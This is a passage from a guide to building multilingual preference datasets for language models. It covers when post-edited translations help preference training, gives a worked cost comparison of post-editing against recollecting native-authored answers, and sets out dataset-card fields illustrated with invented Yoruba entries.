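Preference training also changes only the relative probability of the two answers in a pair, and both may remain unlikely. Berger and colleagues started with a model that often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the text it was given to translate. Preference training alone raised its automatic quality score from 65.1 to 72.9. Training it to imitate the post-edits raised the score to 93.6, and imitation followed by preference training raised it to 94.8. But imitation would also teach the model any translationese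 left in the post-edits.

Old post-edits lose value as models improve. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) trained a recent model on 24,000 English-to-Hindi pairs made from corrections to older systems' output. Ordinary DPO did not increase the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks. The corrected texts still followed the older systems' wording and were mostly worse than what the new model could already write.

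Their own method lowers the probability of both versions while keeping the model close to its original answers. It raised the pass rate by 14.9 points, and professional translators measured a similar gain of 13.8 points, with a small loss of accuracy. Repairing answers pasted from a translation tool years ago could also make them slightly less accurate.

#### Where they fail for open-ended answers

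In translation, the source sentence determines what both versions should mean. But an open-ended prompt has many good answers, and the English draft behind an undeclared translation is usually missing, so the editor can't tell whether an odd claim is a translation error or what the annotator meant.

The two versions also share their content, so the pair carries almost no information about which advice is more helpful. This is fine for the grandmother's message, where the model needs to learn the change of pronoun. It works badly for the Yoruba speaker whose uncle wants a loan, because the preferred answer is still four tips and a referral to a financial adviser, even if an editor makes them read smoothly.

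For open-ended answers, such pairs should therefore only supplement ordinary comparisons. A project can have someone write a third answer from scratch, then ask a native reader to compare it with the post-edited one without knowing which is which.

### A worked budget

Consider a dataset of 2,000 pairs from four annotators, in which the project suspects 500 pairs (25%). It can recollect, by having someone write a new answer from scratch, or post-edit the suspect one. All the figures below are assumptions:

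- Each suspect pair has one suspect answer.
- Writing an answer takes 25 minutes and post-editing one takes 12.
- A second speaker reviews each replacement in 5 minutes.
- Two people judge the new pair, at 5 minutes each.
- Everyone earns $12 an hour and works ten hours a week, and all four annotators stay.

The judging time allows for long answers. Ki and colleagues paid people $16 an hour to judge English-to-Spanish translations, and they took a median of 30 minutes to judge 40 single sentences, or 45 seconds each.

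| | Recollection | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| New or edited answer | 25 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Review | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Two judgments | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total per pair | 40 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Total for 500 pairs | 333 hours | 225 hours |
| Pay | $4,000 | $2,700 |
| Duration | 8.3 weeks | 5.6 weeks |

Post-editing the 500 answers costs $1,300 (about a third) less than collecting new native-authored ones, but the project must label the results as post-edited. If the dataset is meant to provide native writing, collecting new answers is probably worth the extra money.

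The saving also depends on how many edited answers turn out to need rewriting, at 25 minutes each. If more than 52% do, post-editing takes longer than recollection. On the other hand, with the error rates used above, about 27% of the flagged answers (136 of the 500) would actually be native. An editor could leave most of these alone, whereas recollection would discard them all.

Removing the annotator who wrote a suspect answer would disrupt the plan, because once someone else writes the replacement, only one person may be left who wrote neither answer and can judge the pair impartially.

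At the same rates, collecting all 2,000 pairs would have cost $28,000 if people had written both answers in each pair and a second speaker had reviewed them. Review accounts for $4,000 of this, the same as the cost of the later re-collection, so preventing translation doesn't by itself justify the cost of reviewing every answer. Review also catches factual errors and misunderstood prompts. The test calls should come first, as they cost much less, at $96 for four applicants and a reader.

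### What the dataset card should record

OLDI's *Contribution Guidelines* provide a template for the dataset card. WMT asks contributors to describe their workflow and give standard codes for the language and script. It also asks them to report the number and expertise of the translators, and any independent review, in an accompanying paper. Preference data needs more documentation than this, because the prompt, each answer and the verdict can have different origins. The table gives invented entries for a Yoruba project.

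| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Language, variety and script | Yoruba (ISO 639-3: yor; Glottocode: yoru1245), as written in Osogbo; Latin script (Latn) |
| Prompt | Photograph, with a question composed in Yoruba |
| Origin of each answer | Native-authored, human-translated, post-edited, raw machine translation, model-written or unknown |
| Source text, if any | English draft, included |
| Tool, if any | Name, version, date of use and licence |
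| Raw output, if any | Included beside the edited answer |
| Author | Annotator 3; first language Yoruba; wrote 24% of answers |
| Verdict | Three separate votes, all by people who read the answers in Yoruba |
| Review | Annotator 1 read the answer and marked no phrases |
| Tests | 200 answers tested; method, error rates and estimated translated share |
| Repairs | 80 answers relabelled from native-authored to post-edited, with the date and reason |
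| Rules and pay | Full instructions; hourly rate for each task |

Every item should include the origin, tool, author and verdict fields, and the card should summarise them, because people often merge datasets and lose the card. "Unknown" has to be an allowed value, or contributors who aren't sure will choose "native-authored".

Replacing annotators' names with numbers protects their identities only if there are enough annotators. If a language has a single contributor, neighbours will know who wrote the data, so that person should see the dataset card and agree to it before the project publishes anything.
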